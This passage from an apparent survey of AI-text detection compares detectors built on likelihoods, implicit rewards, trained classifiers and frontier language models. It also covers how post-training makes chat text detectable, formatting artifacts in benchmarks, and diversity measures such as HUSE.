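A second problem is that the prompt and the text may not show who did the work, and a better scoring model would not solve this. One person may develop an argument and ask a model to polish it, while another pastes in a prompt that a different model wrote. If both end up with the same prompt and final text, any method that uses only those two must give both people the same score. If one person had contributed 80% of the work and the other 0%, that score would be wrong by at least 40 percentage points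 for one of them.

Amin and colleagues did not test a detector, and they accept that detection can work when human and machine text differ statistically. But the detectors in this section also add up log-likelihoods without regard to what the tokens mean. If a model assigns "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" the same probability in a medical answer, swapping one for the other barely changes the score, even if one dose is dangerous.

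## How training on human preferences makes text detectable

A chat model's text is much easier to detect than text from the base model it was built from, even when both use the same decoding rule. The difference comes from post-training, which includes training on example responses and training on human preferences. Some detectors measure the effect of post-training directly, by scoring how closely a text matches what human raters are thought to like.

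### Base models and chat models compared

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared open base models with the chat models made from them. Both kinds continued the openings of human essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and research abstracts. All the models used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, and the researchers kept only continuations about as long as the human originals. Pangram's detector flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag chat text more often than base text, and it also wrongly flagged more human text than the others did.

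Different prompts explain part of the gap in detection rates, since base models received a plain opening to continue and chat models received an instruction. When Anand and colleagues gave three chat models the plain opening, detectors still flagged the chat models' text 31 to 90 percentage points more often than the base models' text.

A trained classifier may miss text from base models because its training data included little of it, so a low detection rate doesn't show that base models write like people. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on text from a base model and all its post-trained versions. The detector identified text from all of these models well, though post-training still made detection easier.

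Detectors that need no labelled examples show a similar pattern. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on RAID, a public benchmark for detectors. The table shows their AUROC for three pairs of models.

| Model | Log-likelihood, non-chat version | Log-likelihood, chat version | Binoculars, non-chat version | Binoculars, chat version |
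|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| MPT | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Cohere | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Anand and colleagues also compared the texts without a detector. Starting from each word of a text, they found the longest run of words that also appears in a huge collection of writing, nearly all from before 2023. In news articles, these runs averaged 11.7 words for human text, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for chat models. The human figure is probably inflated, because the collection includes some of the same sources as the human text. But chat models had shorter runs than base models in all five genres.

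*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026), however, found no significant difference between four base models and their instruction-trained versions in how often they used 24 features of style, such as headings and semicolons. This is weak evidence that the training has no effect. In three of the four pairs, the average ratio of a feature's frequency in the model's text to its frequency in human text more than doubled after training, but the features varied so much that even increases of this size were not significant.

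None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. Anand and colleagues point out that the difference could come from the example responses, the preference data or formatting conventions, and that separating these causes would require training the same base model in several controlled ways.

### How a reward changes the model's probabilities

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for an answer $y$ to a request $x$. When developers train reward models, they usually assume that a rater's chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of two points to 88%.

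Preference training then looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high rewards without moving too far from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right)$$

The KL term is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new model's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the training penalises it. This problem has an exact solution:

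$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question about boiling an egg.

| Answer | Reward | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
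| Curt | 0 | 60% | 27.9% | 7.2% |
| Plain | 1 | 30% | 37.9% | 26.8% |
| Friendly, with numbered steps | 2 | 10% | 34.3% | 66.0% |

With the weaker penalty, the model gives the friendly answer two-thirds of the time, although that answer was originally the rarest. A person may easily have written the same answer, but the model is detectable because it writes this way so often. For the same reason, preference training can also reduce the diversity of a model's answers.

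Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so the log-ratio ranks the answers in the same order as the reward model. With β = 1, the log-ratios in the example are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are one point apart, like the rewards. Anyone who has both models can therefore recover the ranking without the reward model. Researchers call the log-ratio an implicit reward, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses it to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

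The log-ratio is also a version of the likelihood-ratio test, which is the best possible detector. It uses the chat model in place of the unknown machine and the base model, which learned to predict human text, in place of human writers.

However, the same algebra works for any two models that can produce the same texts. If a developer trained a model to talk like a pirate, the log-ratio of that model to the base model would be an "implicit reward" for pirate talk, even if no rater liked it. So the implicit reward reflects human preferences only to the extent that those preferences drove the training.

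### ReMoDetect: a reward model turned into a detector

If preference training pushes models towards answers with high rewards, a reward model might score their text higher than human text. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested this with an open reward model of about 500 million parameters from the OpenAssistant project. On stories by GPT-4, the reward model's scores alone gave an AUROC of 0.93, better than average log-likelihood (0.86) but worse than Fast-DetectGPT (0.96). Its average AUROC on GPT-4's text across stories, news and biomedical answers was lower, at 0.79.

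Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model further on HC3, a collection of questions with answers from both people and ChatGPT. They used the usual training rule for reward models but always treated ChatGPT's answer as the preferred one. To stop the model from learning quirks of this collection, they penalised changes to its scores on its original preference data. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half the sentences in the human answers, and trained the model to score these mixed texts between the human and machine answers. The table shows the results on GPT-4's text as they added each step.

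| Training | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 0.790 | 17% |
| Prefer ChatGPT's answers to human ones | 0.905 | 39% |
| Also stay close to the original scores | 0.955 | 59% |
| Also place mixed texts in between | 0.979 | 77% |

Lee and colleagues compared the finished detector, ReMoDetect, with eight others, including average log-likelihood, DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and two trained classifiers. On stories, news and biomedical answers from six chat models, ReMoDetect had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.919 for Fast-DetectGPT, the next best. On a second collection of essays, news and stories, it reached 0.999, against 0.952 for the best alternative. It also beat GPTZero on all the models in the first collection except Gemini Pro.

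The advantage was larger at a 1% false positive rate. ReMoDetect caught 70% of GPT-4's biomedical answers, 79% of its news articles and 82% of its stories, compared with 18%, 33% and 44% for Fast-DetectGPT. These figures are imprecise because each genre had only 150 human texts, and 1% of that is one or two texts.

Starting from a reward model seems to have helped ReMoDetect work on unfamiliar text. An ordinary classifier trained on HC3 had an AUROC of 0.998 on ChatGPT's answers from that collection but only 0.24 on stories by Claude 3 Opus, far worse than guessing. ReMoDetect scored 0.995 on the same stories. The two detectors also differed in other ways, such as the use of mixed texts, so the reward model may not explain the whole improvement.

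ReMoDetect also detected text from a version of OLMo that had been trained on example responses but not on preferences, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.99. Lee and colleagues suggest that the example responses already reflect what people prefer. ReMoDetect may instead have learned a general chat-model style from ChatGPT's answers, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about rewards than the performance of the original reward model, which was not trained for detection.

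### The Implicit Reward Model detector

Liu and colleagues avoid both the separate reward model and the extra training. Their Implicit Reward Model detector (IRM) scores a text with a small chat model and its base model:

$$r(y)=\sum_i \ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_0(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

If the chat model gives the word "crucial" a 4% probability and the base model gives it 1%, the word adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the score. A word like "capybara" adds nothing if both models give it the same low probability. IRM therefore corrects for unusual subjects more directly than Binoculars does. However, developers train chat models to answer requests, and IRM leaves out the request, so the score only approximates the reward in the derivation.

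Liu and colleagues tested IRM on DetectRL, a collection that includes research abstracts, news, stories and reviews. In the table, IRM, Binoculars and the other likelihood detectors all use Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters. This makes the comparison fairer, but Binoculars normally uses larger models. The last three rows show results for ordinary reward models.

| Detector | AUROC, average of four genres | AUROC, text from Claude Instant |
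|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Binoculars | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.37 |

IRM's lead was much smaller on a separate collection of text from newer models. IRM and ReMoDetect both had an average AUROC of 0.98 on text from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Binoculars had 0.97. Binoculars was slightly better on both DeepSeek models.

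IRM's performance depends heavily on the model pair. Across the four DetectRL genres, its AUROC was 0.98 with Llama 3.2 1B, 0.85 with Gemma 2 2B, 0.76 with Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.74 with Qwen3 8B. Larger or newer pairs were often worse, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. Someone using IRM would need labelled examples to find out whether a pair works, which removes some of the advantage of needing no training.

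The score is also a sum over tokens, so the best threshold depends on the length of the text. In some later tests, where lengths varied a lot, Liu and colleagues divided the score by the number of tokens.

IRM did worse on human texts that a language model had polished. DetectRL counts these as human, but polishing raises their implicit reward, and the AUROC fell to 0.85. IRM also did poorly on text from models without chat training, as one would expect from a detector that measures the effect of post-training. Its AUROC was 0.62 for Mistral and 0.58 for MPT, compared with 0.99 and 0.92 for their chat versions. Liu and colleagues report no catch rates at low false positive rates, so it is unclear how IRM would perform where wrong accusations do serious harm.

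### Whether a higher reward means better text

If these detectors respond to reward, they recognise machine text because it has more of what a model predicts human raters will like. Some of the detectable difference might then be clearer explanations or more complete answers, so it would not simply be a defect.

The results for ordinary reward models in Liu and colleagues' tests count against this interpretation. Two were close to chance overall, and one had an AUROC of 0.27 on reviews, so it usually scored human reviews above machine ones. Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer set of reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, reached AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.71 across the four genres. This may be partly because reward models learn only from answers to the same request, so their scores for texts on different subjects are not strictly comparable. But the results also suggest that much of what IRM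 measures is a general chat-model style, which may not come from raters' preferences.

Even a real excess of reward might not be an excess of quality, because a reward model measures quality imperfectly. Suppose the reward is the sum of true quality and the reward model's error, and that across the base model's answers these are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. With β = 1, the solution above raises the average reward by 2 points, 1 from quality and 1 from error. The answers improve, but by only half the increase in reward, and a detector based on reward would respond to the error as well as the quality.

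This simple case assumes that the errors follow the same pattern however far training goes. In practice, a reward model may be less reliable for answers unlike those its raters compared, and training may push the language model towards such answers. Quality could then stop rising, or even fall, while the reward and the text's detectability keep increasing, a problem called over-optimisation.

To test whether detectability reflects quality or over-optimisation, researchers could save copies of a model at several stages of preference training and ask new raters to compare each copy's answers with human answers to the same requests. If ratings rose along with detectability, the difference between human and machine text would at least partly reflect quality as readers see it. If ratings levelled off or fell while detectability kept rising, over-optimisation would be the better explanation. Some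 tasks would need answers that can be checked, because wrong answers can persuade raters. Researchers could also run a detector on human and machine answers that the new raters had scored equally. If it could still separate them just as well, it would be relying on something other than what those raters value.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran such tests. The closest evidence comes from Anand and colleagues, who had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare 50 pairs of chat-model and base-model texts. Counting each tie as half a win, Claude preferred the chat model's text 94% of the time for fluency and 97% for relevance. One of the researchers rated a smaller set without knowing which model had written each text, and also favoured the chat models. So both preferred the text that detectors scored as less human-like. But Claude is a chat model and may favour a similar style. The comparison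 also did not include human text, so it can't show whether post-training made the writing better than human writing or only better than a base model's.

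## Trained classifiers and language models as detectors

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which differences separate human from machine text. Most of the detectors described so far instead apply a measure that researchers chose in advance, such as average log-likelihood or implicit reward. Pangram, one of the most accurate commercial detectors, is a trained classifier. By late 2026, some general-purpose language models were about as accurate as Pangram when researchers simply asked them whether a human or an AI wrote a text.

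### Learning from paired texts

Developers usually build a classifier from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next token with a layer that produces a single number $p$, the estimated probability that the passage is machine-written. During training, a program compares $p$ with the correct label $y$, which is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text, and computes a loss:

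$$L=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. How much a text affects this adjustment depends on the error, $p-y$. If the classifier gives a human text a 0.1% probability of being machine-written, the error is only 0.001, and the text barely changes the network. A human text given a probability of 95% has roughly 950 times as much effect.

A classifier can also reach a low loss for the wrong reasons. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the machine examples were school essays, it could score perfectly by recognising reviews. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram's developers try to prevent this. For each human text, they have a language model write a "mirror" on the same subject and of about the same length. To mirror a review, they ask for a review of the same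 business with the same star rating. To mirror an essay, they ask a model to suggest a title for it, then ask for an essay with that title. They also remove giveaways from the mirrors, such as an opening line that announces the essay.

A classifier trained on paired human and machine texts may not work on other kinds of text. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained small classifiers on 168 combinations of model, prompt type and genre. They first removed headings, bullet points and stock phrases from the machine texts, and web addresses and repeated spaces from the human ones. The classifiers were almost perfect on new texts from the same combination, but much less accurate when the prompt, model or genre changed. In some settings, accuracy was closely related to changes in features such as verb tense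 or pronoun use, but no single feature explained the drop in every setting.

### Retraining on wrongly flagged texts

More varied training data should help with this problem, but adding random examples soon stops improving the classifier. Emi and Spero had a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them reviews. Their classifier showed no noticeable improvement beyond about 40,000 examples per genre, and even 100,000 per genre did not raise its accuracy above 98%. By then it classified most texts correctly with high confidence, so its error on them was close to zero and it learned almost nothing from them.

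The developers therefore looked for hard negatives, human texts that the classifier wrongly flags. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and collect false positives.
3. Have language models write a mirror of each one.
4. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training data, retrain the classifier, and repeat for as long as it improves.

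The mirrors in step 3 matter because if the developers added only the human texts, the classifier could learn to label every formulaic product review as human, including machine-written ones. With both versions, it has to find differences between a person's formulaic review and a model's.

On human texts kept out of training, this procedure cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%, and for Wikipedia articles the rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. This comparison covers only false positives, so it doesn't show whether the retrained classifier missed more machine text. In a separate test on emails, a genre the developers had left out of training, the classifier flagged 0.8% of human emails and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. It flagged none of the 91 essays by non-native speakers from Liang and colleagues' study.

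Emi and Spero work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, so these are the company's own figures. The company now makes stronger claims in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), which gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. These three figures can't all describe the same texts under the usual definitions, because a detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.0041% must have an AUROC of at least 0.9965.

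### Independent tests of commercial detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram and two competitors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with an older open classifier trained on text from GPT-2. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Originality.ai is a trained classifier. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table shows the detectors' errors when text scoring above 0.5 counted as machine-written.

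| Detector | Human passages flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-2 classifier | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The GPT-2 classifier caught nearly all the machine text only because it flagged nearly everything. Pangram flagged no human passages, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

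Originality.ai did much better in another part of the same study, missing no more than 4.5% of the machine passages in any combination of genre and model. For that comparison, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that best separated the human passages from the machine ones in the test. They did this because the companies don't disclose how they set their own thresholds, and they wanted to compare every detector at its best. The best thresholds varied widely, with Pangram's ranging from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. A user could not find these values without labelled texts of the same kind, so the table is a better guide to ordinary use.

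The mix of texts may also have made the task easier. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and their prose may be easy to tell apart from a current model's. The detectors made more errors on very short texts. For human passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% in one genre, restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's reached 3.3%.

Epoch AI tested newer models and more recent human writing, using the detector versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote some passages from a plain request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and others after reading samples of one author's work and being asked to write something new in the same style.

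| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plain request, missed of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Author imitation, missed of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Author imitation, science only, missed of 99 | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

Most of the errors were in a few groups of texts. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. Pangram missed only one of the 99 fiction imitations but a quarter of the scientific ones, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini. The strict conventions of scientific writing may explain the higher miss rate, as with the research abstracts in Akpinar and colleagues' study.

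The miss rates also depend on how "mixed" verdicts are counted. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes give this verdict to texts they classify as part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted these as misses. If they count as detections, Pangram missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%. Neither detector gave a "mixed" verdict to any human passage. With no errors on 495 human passages, the true false positive rate could still be about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author supplied five passages.

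Other products are far less reliable. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* describes a test of five tools on ten of the organisation's articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram rated all ten as 0% machine-written, and Originality.ai rated none above 1%. ZeroGPT's ratings ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker.ai's from 71% to 100%. Ten similar articles can't establish an error rate, but the results show that an accusation based on a detector means little unless it names the detector.

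### Mathematical writing

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) show in *SnapJudge* how much worse a good classifier can perform on unfamiliar text. They took papers from 2019 to 2021, removed a proof or a paragraph of prose, and asked a language model to fill the gap after reading the rest of the paper. The table shows how many passages by five leading models each detector caught. All figures except Pangram's own verdicts are at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

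| Detector | Prose | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 4, its own verdicts | 69% | 32% |
| Pangram 4, threshold reset | 87% | 66% |
| Classifier trained on mathematical papers | 92% | 88% |
| Same, but reading an image of the page | 93% | 92% |

Pangram's own verdicts caught only a third of the proofs, but it caught twice as many when Huang and colleagues reset the threshold on its scores to suit these papers. Pangram missed some of the remaining proofs because the software that extracted text from the PDF files garbled formulas. When Pangram read the papers' original typesetting code instead and the researchers again reset the threshold, it caught 88% of the proofs. The results with reset thresholds are somewhat imprecise because the researchers set the thresholds to allow a 0.1% false positive rate on 3,000 human passages, which is only three passages.

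The classifiers trained on mathematical papers could detect the machine-written proofs. Huang and colleagues rejected the explanation that these proofs stand out because they contain more errors.

Binoculars did far worse here than in Perrone and Romano's test. That test allowed ten times as many false positives and used other kinds of writing, so the results don't directly conflict. But Binoculars also failed on the prose passages, so unusual formulas can't be the only reason. Given the typesetting code, it caught 10% of prose by open models and only 0.2% of prose by leading models. Likelihood detectors may therefore not work on text from the strongest models.

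### Asking a language model who wrote a text

In May 2026, readers accused a writer of using AI for a story in the literary magazine *Granta*. Critics mocked the magazine for asking Claude whether AI had written the story. Earlier research supported the critics, since language models had been worse at this task than trained detectors. But Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the best models had caught up with those detectors.

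Desai and colleagues gave each model one document at a time, without web access or examples, and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The model had to quote the evidence, explain its reasoning and estimate the share of each that came from AI. The main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none, a difference too small to rank them.

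Bradley Emi, who co-wrote the study, works at Pangram Labs. Another co-author works at Google DeepMind, which developed Gemini, and a third co-wrote Pangram's technical report.

Language models have quickly become more accurate detectors. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on a smaller sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 from 2025 reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Among the 61 models with a score on a standard index of general capability, detection accuracy correlated with capability at 0.94. This doesn't show that general capability alone produces the skill, because newer models have probably also seen more machine-written text, and more discussion of its typical features, in their training data.

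Familiarity with particular styles does seem to matter. In a separate test, the three best models named the right company for about 98% or more of texts written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On texts from eight other developers, the best of the three named the right one 35% of the time. They also rarely identified the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

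Polished writing, in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or revised the prose, was the hardest case. The leading models recognised the AI's part in the prose 77% to 81% of the time, and ProseLens, a trained detector, did so 48% of the time. But in one collection, the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words, and Desai and colleagues still labelled the result as AI prose. They left Pangram out of this comparison because it classifies a text as AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so its results could differ from their labels without being wrong.

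Many of the test documents were already public, so they might have been in the models' training data. To check whether this mattered, Desai and colleagues tested the models on 200 stories that appeared after the training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. They also used 1,000 news articles published after all the models' release dates, but nobody knew for certain who had written them. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram classified as human, far above its earlier rate of 0.01%. Some of these may be false positives, and others may be machine-written articles that Pangram missed. The comparison also could not reveal mistakes that both detectors made.

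A language model's explanation can help a person check its verdict, but its reasons can be bad. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was written before language models were in use. When it made this argument about texts that expressed human ideas in machine prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. But dates rarely decided the verdict. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the leading models changed their verdict on the prose for at most four documents.

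Cost also favours general-purpose models. At standard prices, judging 1,000 documents averaging 751 words cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

### Line breaks and other accidental clues

A detector can score well on a test collection by picking up traces of how researchers assembled it. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten widely used sets of scientific texts. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, but gave it no information about which words the texts contained. On three sets of research abstracts, it outperformed every proper detector they tested, scoring between 0.951 and 0.997 on macro-F1, a measure close to accuracy when the two classes are equally common.

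The main clue was formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, typically after about 76 characters, while the machine abstracts came straight from a model as unbroken text. In two of the three sets, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts, so checking for a double space classified about 99% of the texts correctly. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave all the texts the same formatting, the simple classifier's score on one set fell from 0.997 to 0.729.

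To find out whether existing detectors use such clues, they gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones without changing a word. As a comparison, they made a similar edit that kept the typical machine formatting. Human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of the correct verdicts of one public detector, trained on the HC3 collection, across the three sets, after subtracting the reversals caused by the comparison edit. The detector had originally caught fewer than half of the machine abstracts, and these may have been the ones with the most machine-like formatting. Over all the machine abstracts, its average score fell less, by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score of another detector, RADAR, barely changed.

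Giving all texts the same formatting before training can reduce the problem. This raised macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.65 for detectors trained on the affected sets and tested on sets without the formatting clue. Formatting does not explain every high score, because human and AI texts in some of the unaffected sets could be told apart almost perfectly by their words.

Accidental clues can also come from the conditions in which people write. A strict brief, a house style or a website's template might make human text look more like a machine's. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) tested part of this idea in Russian by comparing texts that the same model had written for the same task, but with differently worded instructions. Because the author was the same, any change in score came from the conditions.

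With the changed instructions, three of the study's four scoring methods (a fixed index of style features, a trained classifier and a likelihood score) rated the texts as less machine-like, while the fourth, a language model acting as judge, rated them as more machine-like. The study compared only machine-written texts, so it is indirect evidence about people who write to a strict brief.

In Kirichenko's collection, a classifier could also easily learn to recognize a text's source instead of machine writing, because the source alone separated the human texts from the machine ones with a median AUROC of 1. Removing emphasis symbols while preparing the files left the words intact but changed which lines the software treated as headings, and confident machine verdicts switched to human.

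### One essay with conflicting verdicts

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer (2026) found that Pangram's rating of a passage could depend on how much text it received. A reader had accused him of using AI in an essay from the previous year. Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written with high confidence, but it rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human, also with high confidence. When deBoer divided the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too.

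The percentages are Pangram's estimates of how much of the text is machine-written, not its confidence in the verdict. This makes the verdicts harder to reconcile, because an essay with no machine-written text can't contain an entirely machine-written section.

How Pangram handles long documents may explain part of the conflict. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which used Pangram on analysts' reports, describes how Pangram splits documents of more than 400 words into segments, scores each one and combines the results. When deBoer submitted the whole essay, the flagged section may therefore have shared a segment with other sentences. The smaller pieces may have contained too little evidence to flag. That May, Pangram Labs had changed how it divides documents of more than 450 words (Pangram Labs, 2026). In *Meet Pangram 3.3*, the company also acknowledged that an earlier version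 sometimes labelled the later parts of long machine-written texts as human.

DeBoer says that no language model wrote or edited any of the essay. Nobody else can confirm this, because the essay dates from after ChatGPT's release. But the verdicts contradict one another, so at least one must be wrong whoever wrote the essay.

A single case can't show how often this happens, especially when the accuser chose which section to test. A 5,000-word essay contains about 16 sections of 300 words. If each section independently had a 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged, about 8% of human-written essays this long would contain at least one flagged section. At the 0.0041% rate that Pangram reports for its newest version, less than 0.1% would. Someone who searches a writer's entire archive for a suspicious passage has many more chances to find a false positive, which the published rate for a single document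 does not account for.

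## Reduced diversity and recurring plots and ideas

Each text a model writes can be as good as a person's, even if its texts vary much less than people's do. Most tests of machine text don't reveal this lack of variety, because readers judge one passage at a time. A reader who sees a single story can't know whether the model would have given nearly the same story to everyone else who asked.

### Why single texts hide a lack of diversity

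Suppose 100 people each write a story about a lost dog, and a model answers the same request 100 times. The model returns the same excellent story every time, and one of the better writers could easily have written it. A rater who reads one story at a time has no reason to mark it down, and a judge who sees only one story can only guess whether a person or the model wrote it. But a judge who reads two stories from the same source can easily tell, because two people would almost never write the same story word for word.

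In this example, the model writes its story with probability 1, while the chance that a person would write exactly those words is close to 0. The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is therefore close to 1, its maximum. With a likelihood-ratio test, a single copy would be enough to identify the story as the model's. Readers can't run that test because, although they may have a good sense of what people write, they can learn the model's habits only by reading a lot of its output.

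Real models vary more than this. Suppose a model words every story differently but chooses evenly among only five plots, while people choose evenly among 100. Ten stories make 45 pairs. On average, nine of the model's pairs would share a plot, compared with about one human pair in every two batches of ten. A reader of all ten stories would probably notice the repetition, which can't be seen in a single story.

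Some detectors measure diversity within a single text by how rarely it repeats sequences of words, but a story with a rich vocabulary can still have the same plot as all the model's other stories.

### HUSE: quality and diversity in one score

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, proposed a score called HUSE that covers both quality and diversity. It is based on the best possible classifier for telling human text from machine text when the two are equally common. The ideal score is twice that classifier's error rate:

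$$L^*=2\times\text{(lowest possible error rate)}=1-\text{TV}$$

A score of 1 means that the classifier can only guess, and 0 means that it is always right. The best classifier is the likelihood-ratio test, which needs only the probability that people would write the text and the probability that the model would. HUSE estimates them in four steps:

1. Collect 100 human sentences and 100 machine sentences for the same task.
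2. Ask 20 online workers to rate how typical each sentence is. Their average rating stands in for the probability that a person would write it. For Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each comment really occurred.
3. Compute each sentence's log-likelihood under the model and divide it by the sentence's length.
4. Guess each sentence's source from the 16 other sentences with the most similar pair of numbers. HUSE is twice the error rate of these guesses.

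Hashimoto and colleagues then repeat step 4 with the human ratings alone. Twice that error rate is the quality score, HUSE-Q. If adding the model's probabilities makes the guesses more accurate, they attribute the improvement to a lack of diversity that raters could not see:

$$\text{HUSE-D}=1+\text{HUSE}-\text{HUSE-Q}$$

The model with one excellent story would have a HUSE-Q close to 1, since raters would find nothing wrong with the story. Its HUSE would be close to 0, because the story can be identified as machine-written from the model's probabilities, so its HUSE-D would also be close to 0.

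The table shows results for neural models of the time. The headline task was to summarise a news story in one line.

| Task and temperature | HUSE | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies, 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

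Lowering the temperature made the headlines look much better to raters. The classifier's accuracy fell from 71% to 54%, close to guessing, when it used only the ratings, but rose from about 74% to 87% when it also used the model's probabilities. For chat replies, the quality gain was just as clear, but the drop in the total score from 0.56 to 0.49 is within sampling error for 200 sentences.

For example, when the Buffalo Bills dismissed their president, a person wrote the headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Workers rated it just as typical as the model's plainer headline, but the model was extremely unlikely to write it because "front office" is an unusual term for a club's management.

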